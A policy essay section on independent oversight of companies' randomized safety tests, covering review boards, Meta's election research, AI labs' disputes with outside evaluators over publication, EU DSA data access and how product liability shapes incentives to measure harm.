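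Review boards provide another check, but mostly before a study begins. After the outcry over its news feed experiment, Facebook set up an internal process for employees to review proposed research. These reviewers understand the product and can stop a reckless study. But the company pays their salaries, so they have little reason to insist on publishing a result that would embarrass it.

If a company runs an experiment with a university, the university's review board can review it. MIT's board approved the four-week study of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues, who also registered it beforehand. Companies could commit to board approval and advance registration for any experiment that measures serious harm. A board could also require publication as a condition of approval, which would partly fix the weakness Meyer sees in boards that approve a plan and never check what happens next.

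### Independence by permission

During the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on several studies of its platforms. In one, the company replaced the usual feed with a chronological one for a random group of users who had agreed to take part. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms and seen more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes had hardly changed.

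Meta's academic partners had much more freedom than most company researchers. They registered their plans, Meta didn't pay them, and they had the final say over the content of the main papers. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe its work, praised the studies as rigorous in *Independence by permission* (2023) but wrote that "independence by permission is not independence at all". For privacy reasons, only Meta's employees could handle the raw data, and the academics relied on them to learn what data existed. Meta had also decided to go ahead with the project, and could decline to do another.

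A later dispute showed why outsiders need to know about everything that affects a comparison. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its usual feed to reduce misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the study therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the usual feed that was stricter about misinformation than normal. The random assignment was still sound, and the results may be correct for those months, but they could badly mislead someone judging Facebook's feed in an ordinary year.

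AI companies are now having a similar argument with the firms that evaluate their models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company shouldn't edit the main findings that outside reviewers publish, and OpenAI soon took a similar position. Yet both companies were seeking strict control over publication until at least October 5, according to two people who knew about the talks (summarized in Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

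Both companies dispute part of this account. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI says that it removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

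The companies' main worry is that reviewers who work inside them could take secrets to a rival. This is reasonable, because someone who sees how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work. The companies have discussed having employees watch the reviewers, and banning reviewers from working at two companies at once. But the ban would make it harder for reviewers to compare models, and would leave them more dependent on a single client.

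Companies have other good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the exact requests that get past a filter would help attackers. Conversations about suicide or abuse are private, and removing names may not hide who wrote them. An early result can also mislead people if reporters ignore the margin of error.

None of these reasons justifies hiding the main result of a randomized safety test. A company could report, for example, that version B led to 4 hospital admissions per 100,000 users, compared with 3 for version A, and reveal almost nothing about how either model works. If a test exposes a weakness that attackers could use, the company can delay publishing the details until it has fixed the problem, as security researchers usually do with software flaws.

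### What outside oversight would need

An outside reviewer would first need a list of all the safety experiments a company starts, including those it stops early. Before each experiment, the company would record the outcomes it planned to measure, the assignment probabilities and the stopping rules. During the test, it would log every change to either version. Without the full list, a reviewer could check every published result correctly and still be misled, as readers of the antidepressant trials were.

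The reviewer would also need the assignment records to check that chance decided which version each user got. Suppose a company meant to split 2 million users equally, but the records show 1,003,000 on one version and 997,000 on the other. Random assignment would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. More likely, the company lost some users' data, perhaps because the new version crashed, and those users may have been the worst affected.

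The DSA provides some of this. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), approved researchers can ask very large platforms and search engines for internal data to study risks to society, and the Commission gives A/B test results as an example. Platforms must also provide documents explaining the data, such as logs of changes. They can't automatically refuse for commercial reasons, but they can ask for more secure arrangements, such as a protected computer system that the data never leave. When OpenAI's new duties begin, researchers should be able to request such data about ChatGPT.

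*Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that national regulators decide who gets access. Ireland's regulator does much of this work because most of the large platforms are based there. Researchers must belong to a research organization, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. This is a considerable improvement on the situation before the DSA, when, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, researchers had to work closely with a platform or risk legal retaliation.

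The process opened only in October 2025, however, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organizational barriers still hindered researchers. A more basic limit is that researchers can request only data that exist. If OpenAI releases a model to everyone at once, or randomizes the release but counts only thumbs-up ratings, researchers can't learn how the model affected hospital admissions. The DSA doesn't let researchers require an experiment. A regulator with that power could order one when a company's risk assessment depended on an untested safeguard.

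Who pays the reviewers also matters. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator working inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work, though it has said that evaluation shouldn't be arranged this way. If a regulator chose the reviewers and paid them from a fee on all large AI companies, the reviewers would have less reason to please any one company.

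### Does liability discourage measuring harm?

A company's lawyers may advise it not to run a safety test, because the results could end up in court. Suppose the company releases a harmful version B without testing it. As in the earlier example, 5,000 more people are harmed than would have been with version A, but few can show that B was responsible, and 20 of them win $1 million each. If the company had run a test, it would have withdrawn B after 100 extra people were harmed, preventing the other 4,900 harms. But its own data might have helped 60 people win the same amount, raising the total it paid from $20 million to $60 million.

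In 2020 Meta studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week and found that they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for American school districts say that Meta then dropped the research and kept the findings to itself, as Reuters reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Either way, other companies can see that the research became evidence against Meta.

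An A/B test could be especially useful to people suing the company that ran it. In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a safer design was practical. If the company's own test finds that version A causes less harm than version B, and A was already in use, the company has supplied most of the proof. Courts generally don't allow the withdrawal of B as evidence that it was defective, because that would discourage companies from fixing their products, but most do admit the test results.

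The same results can also protect a company. If A causes 3 harms per 100,000 users and B causes 4, only about a quarter of those harmed on B would have been fine on A. Someone who sues usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and some American courts want evidence in drug and chemical cases that the product at least doubled the risk. By that standard, the statistics alone would be enough only if B caused more than 6 harms per 100,000. The comparison doesn't measure harm that both versions cause, so it wouldn't help a company accused of selling a chatbot that was dangerous in either version.

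Not knowing about a product's harms protects a company less than it might seem to. Courts generally expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know, and to test its products accordingly. New EU liability rules cover software and medically recognized psychological harm, for products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Under these rules, if a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court will presume that its product was defective. Choosing not to look for a defect is not a defense, though in most cases a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

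Even so, a harm that nobody has measured is much harder to prove, so companies probably still have an incentive to avoid testing. Removing liability altogether would be a mistake, because victims would have to bear their own losses. The EU's sandboxes suggest a better compromise. Companies there avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan, but they still have to compensate people they harm. Legislators could offer similar terms for products already on sale. A company that registered a safety test, followed its stopping rule and published the result would be protected from fines and punitive damages connected with the test. It would lose that protection if it found that one version was more harmful and kept selling it.
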